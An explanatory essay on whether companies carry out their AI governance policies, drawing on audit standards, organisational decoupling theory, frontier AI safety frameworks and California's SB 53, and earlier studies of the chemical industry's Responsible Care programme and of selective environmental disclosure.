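# Do Companies Do What Their AI Governance Policies Say?

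## What do firms say about how they govern AI, and what would count as doing it?

AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks by which a company decides which AI systems to build, buy and release, and on what conditions. Many companies describe these arrangements to outsiders in statements of principles, annual reports or answers to pollsters. Such accounts of a firm's own conduct are self-reports, and investors, customers and lawmakers rely on them because they have little else. In *Unmitigated?*, a study of public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out that neither regulators nor researchers can see directly how a company manages the risks of its AI. They call disclosure an imperfect proxy. A firm may manage a risk well but keep quiet about it to protect a competitive advantage, or it may disclose the risk and do very little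 about it.

Whether a firm "does what its policy says" also depends on what one is prepared to count as doing it.

### One rule at five levels

One common kind of rule is "We review every high-risk AI system before release." Suppose a bank adopts it and, over the next year, releases 40 systems that the rule covers, including a credit-scoring model and a tool that ranks job applicants.

At the lowest level, the policy exists. The evidence is the document itself, with a date and a record of who approved it. Such a document takes almost no effort to produce, so it is weak evidence that the firm does what the policy says.

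Next, someone has both the job and the authority to do it. An organisation chart will show the job, but authority is harder to show, because it means that the reviewer can hold back a release that a more senior colleague wants, and has the staff and time to review it properly. People often have the job without the authority. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of people who do this work in companies. It finds that the work has become more professional and that toolkits and guidelines have spread, but many practitioners still lack training and support from their own organisation.

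The bank then has to design the control, which is a specific step meant to prevent or detect a problem. It has to decide what "high-risk" means, who makes that judgment, which tests the reviewer runs, what result blocks a release, and what stops a team from going ahead without a signature. A written procedure or a lock in the release software is evidence of this design.

The fourth level is that people carry out the control each time. Suppose reviewers finished 33 of the 40 reviews before release, finished five afterwards and never saw the other two systems. The bank has a policy, a committee and a sensible procedure, but it followed its rule only 33 times out of 40. An examiner has to start from the list of releases to find this out, because the file of completed reviews leaves out the systems that were never reviewed. Even then, if a team labels its own system "low-risk", that system drops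 out of the count.

At the last level, the control changes outcomes. If all 40 systems pass unchanged, the systems may have been good or the reviewers may have been lax, and counting reviews doesn't show which. The bank would need to identify systems that reviewers delayed, changed or stopped, and provide some evidence that customers suffered fewer errors as a result. Organisation theorists call a lasting separation between formal policy and daily work "decoupling", and it can occur at either of these last two levels.

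Most self-reports cover whether a policy exists and who is in charge. The largest collection so far, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), covers 2,972 companies. A language model searched each company's public documents for answers to a fixed set of questions, analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and the companies could correct or add to the results. Of these companies, 43.7% publicly described an AI strategy and 40% reported oversight by the board or a committee. Only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and 72% reported no impact assessment of any kind. Evidence of working controls, such as monitoring or a route for escalating problems, appeared less often than references to policies and committees.

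Those figures measure what companies disclose. Where a document was unclear or incomplete, the researchers recorded "insufficient information" rather than assuming that the practice was missing. But Thomson Reuters, whose foundation ran the project, described the same 72% as companies that "conduct no AI impact assessments", a much stronger claim than the data can support.

Annual reports are similarly general. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of reports in 2025 were classed as substantive, meaning that they described a specific mechanism together with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example of boilerplate is "AI is a rapidly evolving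 technology that may impact our business". Their substantive example is a company that set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a given quarter. The 4.3% figure is somewhat harsh, because each report took the grade given to most of its passages, so one substantive passage among several vague ones did not count. But even the £5 million example describes only a budget and a deadline, so a reader could not tell from it whether anyone did the work.

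### How auditors separate design from operation

Financial auditors faced this problem long before AI companies did and have settled terms for it. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, the auditor tests the design effectiveness and operating effectiveness of each selected control. A control is effective in design if it would achieve its objective when operated as prescribed by competent people with the necessary authority. It is effective in operation if it operated as designed and the person who performed it had the necessary authority and competence. The bank's review could pass on design and fail on operation. The reverse can happen when staff faithfully carry out a check that could never have caught the problem.

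The standard also ranks methods of testing a control by how much evidence they produce. From least to most, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. For the bank, re-performance would mean giving an old case file to a second reviewer and checking whether they find the same faults. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. That rule is directly relevant to surveys, which ask people questions without following up.

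Three further PCAOB rules carry over to AI. Testing a control over a longer period gives more evidence. It generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working. And a control can have some deviations and still count as effective, although the auditor must gather more evidence as the risk rises. Deciding how much deviation to tolerate is harder for AI than for accounts. Missing two reviews in 40 might be acceptable if both models only sort invoices, but might not be if one could help someone build a weapon.

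Technology companies already buy this kind of examination for some of their work. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines the systems of a company that provides services to others. A type 1 report covers a single date. In a type 2 report, the accountant gives an opinion on both the design of the controls and their operation throughout a stated period, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). In one such test, described by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, the auditor samples employees who have left and confirms that the company revoked their access. The equivalent for the bank is to sample ten of the 40 releases and ask for a review dated before each one.

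OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, cites SOC 2 type 2 audits of the company's security controls. SOC 2 criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so an audit against them does not establish whether staff properly judged a model safe enough to release. The reports go only to customers, regulators and others who know the system, not to the general public.

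A wrong self-report need not involve a lie. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, observe that the people who implement a company's safety rules know things that its directors, senior managers and other employees do not. An executive who has read the policy and met the committee can sincerely answer "yes, we review every system" without ever having seen the list of releases. The same authors sort the evidence a reviewer might use by how close it lies to the work:

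- Structural sources, such as organisation charts, board minutes and public statements, show how the company intends to govern itself. They give limited assurance that it follows its own rules.
- Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, let the reviewer confirm that a control exists and trace particular events.
- Operational sources include staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a piece of work from start to finish. They can expose habits that nobody has written down.
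- Technical sources, such as system logs and direct tests of a model, allow a check of safety claims against the system itself.

Nearly everything a company publishes belongs to the structural group. Homewood and colleagues also distinguish compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to contain the risk. A company could pass a compliance review and still fail an adequacy review.

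### Frontier developers and deployers

Two kinds of firms make these promises. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Deployers, such as the bank, use AI in their products or operations, usually built by someone else. Some firms are both, since developers use their own models in-house.

Few companies develop frontier AI models. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published a safety framework by May 2025. A safety framework is a developer's public document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system. Because the framework is public, anyone can compare it with what the company later publishes about a model, but outsiders lack evidence from inside the company. Outcomes are of little help either, because these harms are rare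 or have never happened, so a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that the controls work.

Many thousands of companies deploy AI. According to US Census Bureau figures cited by Saeri and colleagues, 42% of American companies with 250 or more employees used AI in August 2026, up from 33% in January. Across businesses of all sizes, the figure was 22%. Deployers' rules are mostly internal, and outsiders often cannot find out what a company has promised. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest listed companies acknowledge no AI risk in their public documents (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). But a deployer's results are often easier to measure. For example, a bank that scores thousands of loan applications a month can compare error rates before and after it introduces a review.

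So a gap between policy and practice at a frontier developer usually shows up as a dispute over a published text. At a deployer, it is possible that no one outside the firm will notice the gap, and many people inside may not notice it either.

### The forms of self-report

The five main forms differ in who reads them and in what a false statement costs.

| Form | Content | Main readers | If it is false |
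|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Broad values, such as fairness or human oversight | Customers, staff, the press | Usually criticism; a consumer regulator may act on a specific deceptive claim |
| Safety framework | How a frontier developer will assess and limit severe risks | Governments, researchers, other developers | A civil penalty where a law such as California's applies; otherwise loss of reputation |
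| System card | Test results and safeguards for one model | Researchers, business customers, journalists | As for a safety framework, where the law covers the statement |
| Company filing | AI use and AI risk, as told to shareholders | Investors, auditors, regulators | Possible liability under company and securities law |
| Survey answer | One respondent's account of the firm | The pollster and the poll's audience | Normally nothing, as few polls name the firm |

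The Californian law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in force since January 2026. AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, which it may do in a system card. It faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about its compliance, though false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting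 companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

Company filings carry more weight than web pages. In the UK, as Jaworski and Sutton explain, the law requires annual reports, the board is responsible for them, and auditors must confirm that the strategic section agrees with the accounts. But liability also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer statements that nobody could prove wrong. More disclosure also need not mean more information about practice. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) finds that between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, passages about AI per 100 corporate filings rose 6.3-fold, while passages describing AI in actual operation rose 3.3-fold. In a survey, by contrast, a pollster can ask directly whether staff carry out a review every time, but the respondent risks nothing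 by falsely saying yes.

### Four things people call a gap

Critics who describe a "gap" between what a company says and what it does may mean any of four situations, only one of which is a breach.

A company breaks a promise when it makes a definite commitment and then acts against it. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report an allegation of this kind by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. OpenAI's framework, published in May 2026, has four categories of risk, including loss of control, and a system of tiers for grading a model's danger. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra with system cards that give no tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law. The wording of its commitments gives each side some support. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks by tier "where appropriate and practicable",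 which allows exceptions, but it also wrote, with no such qualifier, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. A missing tier on a system card shows that OpenAI did not publish one there, but not whether its staff assigned one internally.

A company may keep a promise fully without outsiders being able to verify it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses only public evidence to score 16 companies against the commitments they made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53%. For the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means that the company had shown the public nothing that earned a mark. It may still guard its weights closely, and it has some reason not to publish details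 of its security.

Some promises are too vague to break. OpenAI wrote in the same framework, "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and it could consult nobody for a year without breaking that promise. Firmer commitments can also leave room for judgment. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards, but it says that whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is partly a matter of "holistic judgment", and OpenAI makes that judgment itself. The word "high-risk" leaves similar room in the bank's rule.

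Companies also change their promises. If the bank amends its rule in June to cover only new systems, updating an old system in July without a review does not break the rule, though a customer who read the January version might feel misled. The fair test is whether the company followed the version in force at the time, so someone has to keep the old versions. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. That duty does not cover every change in the standard, because, as Homewood and colleagues note, some companies define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors have already deployed, so the standard can change while the text stays the same.

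## Why would a firm adopt a policy and not carry it out?

Some firms want credit for a policy without having to follow it. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s that a firm can also end up with an unused policy when nobody there means to deceive anyone. The remedy depends on the reason, because a penalty that would deter a dishonest firm may do little for a confused one.

### Meyer and Rowan's theory

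The classic account is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which they developed from their work on schools. Researchers who looked inside organisations had found that people often broke the rules and failed to carry out decisions. This did not fit the prevailing theories, which held that organisations acquire departments, rules and procedures because these coordinate work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan asked why organisations have so much formal structure if it does so little to coordinate the work.

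Meyer and Rowan argue that lawmakers, professions and the public come to share ideas about what a properly run organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. They call these ideas "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether they work, though the ideas may not be false.

Organisations adopt these structures because looking legitimate makes it easier to attract money, staff and customers. An organisation that lacks the expected structures risks looking negligent. A company needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. It may also employ economists whose analyses nobody reads, so that managers can show investors they acted prudently if a plan fails. Similarly, if the bank's credit-scoring model turned out to discriminate, the bank could point to its AI ethics committee as evidence that it had acted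 prudently.

The new structure causes trouble when it gets in the way of the work. General rules often fit particular cases badly. Rules that come from different parts of society can also contradict each other. For example, the bank's privacy officer may want to delete data on customers' ethnicity that the reviewer needs to test the credit model for discrimination, and the bank cannot fully satisfy both.

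Meyer and Rowan consider several direct ways an organisation could respond when an outside demand does not fit its work, and they find a drawback in each. If it refused the demand, it would lose support. Admitting that its rules do not fit its work would undermine its standing, and promising reform would concede that its present arrangements were inadequate. The easier course is decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the policy but lets staff work as they see fit.

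This arrangement lasts only while nobody inspects the work closely, so organisations avoid inspecting it. Managers hand work to professionals and trust their judgment. They define goals as activities instead of results, so a hospital aims to treat patients, which it can always do, rather than to cure them. They also avoid collecting data that would show how well the work is going. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies often accept an organisation's credentials at face value, because relying on categories is more stable than inspecting the work.

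Meyer and Rowan write that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent". People assume their colleagues are doing their jobs, and they try hard to make things turn out well. The bank executive who sincerely answers "yes" to a pollster relies on the same trust.

The theory applies more to some organisations than to others. Customers and governments can inspect a car, so a carmaker's work has to match its procedures fairly closely. A high school faces less of this pressure because nobody can inspect a graduate in the same way. By this reasoning, a bank that can measure its lending errors should face more pressure to follow its AI policy than a frontier developer whose precautions concern disasters that have never happened. But Meyer and Rowan argued from examples and did not test the theory.

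### Executive pay plans and share buybacks

Decoupling is hard to study across many firms because a researcher has to observe both the policy and the practice at each one. James Westphal and Edward Zajac found two corporate policies for which public records show both.

The first was the long-term incentive plan, under which a company grants its chief executive shares so that the executive gains when shareholders do. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, studied 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades. A substantial number adopted a plan and then used it little or not at all. They later reported in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) that companies had granted no shares under 54% of these plans. Unused plans were especially common at companies with powerful chief executives, who had reason to avoid plans that made their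 pay riskier. Companies that had performed badly also tended to leave their plans unused.

A firm may adopt a policy without carrying it out because investors can reward the announcement alone. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) studied more than 400 corporations over ten years and found that stockholders could react favourably to a plan even when the company did not implement it. These symbolic plans also deterred other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. An unused policy can therefore be worse than no policy, because it satisfies the people who would otherwise have pressed for something stronger.

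Westphal and Zajac's 2001 study examined share buybacks. In a buyback programme, the board authorises the company to buy up to a stated number of its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders. Share prices usually rise on the news. But the plan does not say exactly when the company will buy, so managers can announce a programme and then buy few shares or none. The 412 companies in the sample adopted 544 such plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. After adopting a plan, companies bought an average of 9% of the shares available under it each year. For plans from the preceding ten years, the study's measure of the shares left unbought averaged 57%.

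They then tested what predicted the gap. They built an index of the chief executive's power over the board from four measures:

- the executive's tenure compared with the directors' tenure
- the share of directors who joined after the executive took office
- whether the executive also chaired the board
- how much stock the directors owned.

Westphal and Zajac found that companies carried out less of their buyback programmes when their chief executives were more powerful, or when their directors also sat on the boards of firms that had adopted buybacks or pay plans without using them. They conclude that executives learn from one another that a company can adopt a policy and get away with not carrying it out.

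These effects are small, however. A rise of one standard deviation in the chief executive's power was associated with a fall of about 0.4 percentage points in the yearly purchase rate, which averaged 9%. Companies with board ties to firms that had bought none of their shares purchased about two percentage points less than those with ties to firms that had completed their plans. This association was stronger where the chief executive was powerful, which fits the idea that executives learn the lessons that suit them. These factors explain only a modest part of why some companies bought shares and others didn't.

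Large investors had pressed for buybacks, but in the simpler versions of the statistical model, companies with more stock in the hands of pension funds, banks and other institutions bought back less. Westphal and Zajac suggest that large holders find it hard to sell their shares and care about formal signs of good governance, so they may be easier to satisfy with a symbolic policy.

A company may announce a buyback in good faith and then need the cash for a lawsuit or a price war, so unbought shares don't prove that the promise was empty. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events are random and unlikely to correlate with the chief executive's power. That supports the pattern they found, but it doesn't show that the 57% is a rate of insincerity. According to *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), David Ikenberry, a finance professor at the University of Illinois,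 found that some companies announced programmes they never planned to pursue, but that this was rare. Similarly, a count of missed AI reviews measures the gap between policy and practice, but not whether anyone intended it.

### Policies that staff carry out to no effect

The pay plans and buybacks are cases of policy-practice decoupling, in which a firm adopts a policy but does not carry it out. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that researchers have focused too much on this kind of decoupling and missed a more common and more consequential kind. They call it means-ends decoupling, in which a firm carries out its policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose.

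Suppose a retailer announces that a person will check every job application its screening software rejects. If it never assigns a reviewer, that is policy-practice decoupling. Now suppose it does assign one, who opens every rejected application, sees the software's score and almost always agrees with it. The retailer is following its policy, and an auditor would find a signed record for each rejected applicant. But if the software wrongly rejects people who took time off for an illness, the review leaves them no better off.

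Bromley and Powell link the shift to growing demands for accountability and transparency. These demands push organisations to align their practices with their policies in more and more areas, including some where it is hard to tell whether the practices achieve their goals. Organisations then monitor and evaluate activities whose effects remain unclear. As a result, their internal structures become more complex, they keep reforming themselves, and they often divert resources from their core goals. The retailer might add a second reviewer, a longer form and a monthly dashboard without ever finding out whether the reviewers catch mistakes.

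Means-ends decoupling is also harder to detect through self-reports. If a pollster asks whether the retailer checks rejected applications, the retailer will truthfully answer yes.

### When the paperwork becomes the legal standard

A court or regulator could hold a firm to its policy, but firms also influence what courts expect. Meyer and Rowan noted that powerful organisations try to build their own procedures into society's rules. Carmakers, for instance, try to influence the legal standards that define an adequate car.

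The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this idea in research on US civil rights law. Her theory, called legal endogeneity, is that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations it regulates. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination in employment but did little to specify what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity officers. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these structures as good practice, and employers cited them in court. Over time, Edelman argued, judges came to treat the structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked.

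Such a structure may change little. Westphal and Zajac recount an early case from this research, in which an affirmative action officer at a small liberal arts college issued formal statements that met the legal requirements while preserving discretion over actual hiring and promotion.

AI law could develop in the same way wherever it requires "reasonable" care or "appropriate" testing. If every large bank has an AI committee and a standard review form, a judge deciding whether one bank took reasonable care may look for a committee and a form. The bank would then meet the legal standard even if its reviewers never stopped a faulty system. This prediction comes from employment law and has not been seriously tested with AI, but it is still a reason to worry about weak practices early, before courts and regulators accept them as normal.

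### Confusion, aspiration and recoupling

Westphal and Zajac portray executives who understand the gap and benefit from it. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) suggests that this explains only some cases. The study drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms that faced identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where outsiders knew much less than managers about what the firm did, managers responded deliberately, according to how they saw their interests, which Crilly and colleagues call "faking it". Where outsiders wanted incompatible things, the gap emerged without a plan, and its form depended on how far managers agreed about what was being asked of them. Crilly and colleagues call this "muddling through". Both patterns arose when parts of a firm responded locally,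 without coordination across the company.

A bank whose policy requires a review of every new high-risk AI system could fail to carry it out without anyone intending to. Its customers want instant decisions, its regulator wants each decision explained, and its investors want AI to cut costs. The lending department treats every updated model as a new system and sends it for review, while the personnel department treats a similar update as routine maintenance and does not. Both managers believe they are following the rule, and head office reports in good faith that the bank reviews every high-risk system. Clearly defining "new system" and giving one person the authority to apply the definition would help more than a fine.

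Confusion, unlike self-interest, can explain why firms also neglect controls that cost them almost nothing. The weakness of this explanation is that managers who are asked about a lapse have good reason to call it a misunderstanding. It is also hard to tell whether a firm is confused or self-interested when it could clear up an ambiguity but doesn't.

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen went further in 2013 and defended some of the gap. They argued that "aspirational talk", meaning statements about social responsibility that a firm does not yet live up to, can help produce the change it describes. Once a company has made a public promise, its employees can quote it to their managers, and critics can hold the company to it. If the public insisted that firms announce only what they had already achieved, firms might set lower goals. On this view, a developer that publishes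 a safety framework before it has built every test in it could be taking a useful first step. Meyer and Rowan thought a drawback of promising reform was that it discredits an organisation's present arrangements, but Christensen and colleagues thought this discomfort helps drive improvement.

The pay plans are some evidence against this view, because the symbolic policy made further reform less likely. The wording of a promise also matters. A reader can treat "We aim to review every system by next year" as an aspiration, but "We review every system" describes the present, and if it is false it misleads the reader, even if it later inspires the staff.

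Firms sometimes bring their practice into line with a policy that was at first only formal, which researchers call recoupling. Tim Hallett observed this at an urban elementary school in the United States, where a new principal began to enforce accountability rules that had previously had little effect on classrooms. Teachers lost routines they relied on, and the school went through a period of turmoil. András Tilcsik described a more gradual change at a government agency in a post-Communist country. The agency had adopted a formal budgeting system largely for show, but newer staff believed in it, and as they gained influence the agency began to use it in earnest. Specialists hired to make a company's AI policy look credible may likewise later insist that the company follow it.

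### The theory applied to responsible AI

Responsible AI is the usual name for company policies and methods that address the ethical, legal and social risks of AI. In *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, Horneber (2025) reviewed earlier research to explain why so many organisations struggle to implement responsible AI. Horneber concludes that both policy-practice decoupling and means-ends decoupling contribute to the problem.

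Horneber also gives an important role to the people who build and manage AI systems. Some are "institutional entrepreneurs", who try to change an organisation's accepted ways of working, and others are "custodians", who protect them. Practitioners can therefore drive or block the implementation of a policy. Interviews with AI ethics staff show in more detail how they do this.

The review shows that decoupling theory fits what researchers have found about AI, but this doesn't show that the theory is right, because rival accounts fit much of the same evidence. If a bank releases a model without the required review, its managers may have adopted the policy for show, disagreed about what it covered, or still been building the review process. Researchers need cases where these explanations predict different outcomes.

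### Predictions that separate the explanations

Inspection is the most promising way to test whether firms are deliberately leaving their policies undone. Managers who are faking know what they haven't done, so a credible check should make them do it quickly. Share buybacks, which companies can announce without completing, provide a rough test. From January 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to disclose each quarter how many of their own shares they had bought. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) tracks 365 programmes announced that year and finds that companies became more likely to complete them after the rule took effect. This fits the idea that firms had been failing to follow through on purpose, although other changes in the market could also explain the increase.

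A firm that is muddling through should respond more slowly, because its own managers would not already know what the inspector found. If Christensen and colleagues are right, firms might also respond by promising less. A researcher should therefore count how many policies firms announce after inspections begin, as well as how many they carry out. Otherwise, a rise in the completion rate could mean only that firms had dropped their more ambitious promises.

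What the inspector examines also matters. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to turn unavoidable inspections into a ceremony. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, reach a similar result with a mathematical model of an AI vendor and a business customer. The customer will buy only if the vendor meets a visible minimum, such as a set of documents. The vendor decides how open to make its system to scrutiny and how much to spend on reducing harm. After buying, the customer decides how closely to monitor the system. If switching suppliers is expensive, monitoring is less worthwhile, because the customer can do little about what it finds. A regulator can penalise harm only when there is evidence of it.

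In this model the vendor meets the visible minimum exactly and goes no further. Its effort to reduce harm, *e*, is then

*e* = (*P* / *k*) × (*H* + *A*)

up to the point where no harm remains. Here *P* is the size of the penalty, *k* reflects how costly it is to reduce harm, *H* is the risk of enforcement that comes from the vendor's own openness and the customer's monitoring, and *A* is the added risk from independent audits. The vendor can keep *H* low by disclosing no more than it must, and high switching costs lower it further. It has no such influence over *A*.

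Burnat and Davidson give an example in which the system would cause harm 60% of the time if the vendor did nothing. When the customer is locked in and there is no independent audit, the vendor reduces this to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The numbers are illustrative, so they show the direction of each effect but not its likely size. The vendor's visible compliance is identical in all three cases, so a survey of documentation would show no difference.

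The accounts also imply different patterns of missed reviews. If self-interest drives decoupling, the gap should be widest where a control conflicts most with the interests of powerful people. The bank would then skip reviews of a major lending product with a fixed launch date more often than reviews of software that sorts invoices. If confusion is the main cause, missed reviews should cluster where the rule is ambiguous or where two departments share responsibility, regardless of whose interests are at stake. An examiner with the full list of releases could look for either pattern, but would have to compare products of similar complexity because major products also tend to involve more departments.

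A firm should become more likely to carry out a policy as people who believe in it gain numbers and authority. But Meyer and Rowan regarded delegation to professionals as one way managers avoid inspecting the work. Appointing a head of responsible AI is consistent with both accounts, so it is weak evidence that the firm follows its policy. It would be more informative to know whether that person has ever stopped a release against a senior colleague's wishes, and what happened afterwards.

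Finally, the accounts differ on how long the gap between policy and practice should last. Meyer and Rowan describe decoupling as an arrangement that could last indefinitely, whereas aspirational talk should lead to a narrower gap within a reasonable period. Westphal and Zajac's results suggest that decoupling can become a habit, since companies that had left pay plans unused were more likely to leave buybacks unused too. They also found that early adopters of pay plans were more likely to use them, while later adopters were more likely to want the appearance of control.

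Comparing firms that have old AI policies with firms that have new ones can be misleading. If a survey shows that firms with five-year-old policies carry out more of their reviews, policies may take time to have an effect, or the firms that adopted them early may have been more serious from the start. To tell which, researchers would have to follow the same firms for several years and repeatedly check whether they carried out their reviews.

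## What happened when firms reported on their own social and environmental conduct?

Researchers have studied whether firms keep their promises to reduce pollution. Since 1987, US factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year, whether or not their owners have promised to reduce them. Researchers can therefore compare releases from firms that made a promise with those from similar firms that didn't. The factories supply these figures themselves, but the government decides which chemicals they must count.

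### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member company had to adopt. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in total.

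The codes told companies which functions to perform and what kinds of specialists to employ, but they set no limit on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met that requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

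King and Lenox tested whether members cut their emissions faster than other chemical firms. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

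Members started out dirtier than other firms in the same lines of business, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which compared each firm with its own record in other years, found no significant difference, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore fairly confident that membership did not speed up improvement, but less confident that it slowed it.

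Over the same period, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Many members could truthfully have said in a survey that they had cut pollution since joining. But firms outside the programme accounted for almost all of the industry's faster progress after 1990. Their yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about two points for members.

King and Lenox blame opportunism. Membership made good and bad performers look alike, and after an accident a company could cite it as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Heavy polluters therefore had good reason to join but little reason to pollute less afterwards. King and Lenox also argue that the industry was protecting its reputation rather than the environment. Overfishing reduces fishermen's own future catch, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly if the public notices, and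 a trade association can try to influence public opinion.

There are other possible explanations. Members may have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start, or they may already have made the cheapest reductions. However, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) also found that members did worse. It examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods meant to separate the effect of the programme from the kind of firm that joined it. It estimates that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while plants in the sample were cutting theirs by 4% a year.

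The same two researchers found the opposite result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimates that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different method put the figure at 0.66 accidents, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. One likely reason the results for accidents and emissions differ is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people.

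The emissions studies measured only the result, so they can't show whether staff carried out the codes. A company might have followed all 100 practices without reducing its pollution. Some direct evidence on practice comes from two surveys described by Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American campaign organisation, phoned 192 Responsible Care facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine. The group repeated the survey in 1998, two years after the association had introduced reviews by other companies in the industry, and found that only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

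### How companies choose what to disclose

A company can also mislead people without saying anything false, by publishing only the favourable part of its record. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis and Toffel found a way to measure this practice, known as selective disclosure. The study covers 4,750 listed companies based in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They released it as a working paper in 2014 and published it in 2016 with a third author, Yanhua Zhou.

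Their data came from Trucost, a firm that estimates the environmental damage companies cause. For each company, Trucost listed the kinds of pollution and resource use that matter in its industries and put a cost on each. Marquis and Toffel then calculated:

selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators published − share of total damage those indicators cover

In one example, a railway company publishes 22 of its 27 relevant indicators, or 81%, but those 22 account for only 51% of the damage it causes. Its score is the difference between the two shares, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. The company looks open, but the five indicators it left out account for nearly half of the damage. If it had published only those five, its score would have been about −0.30.

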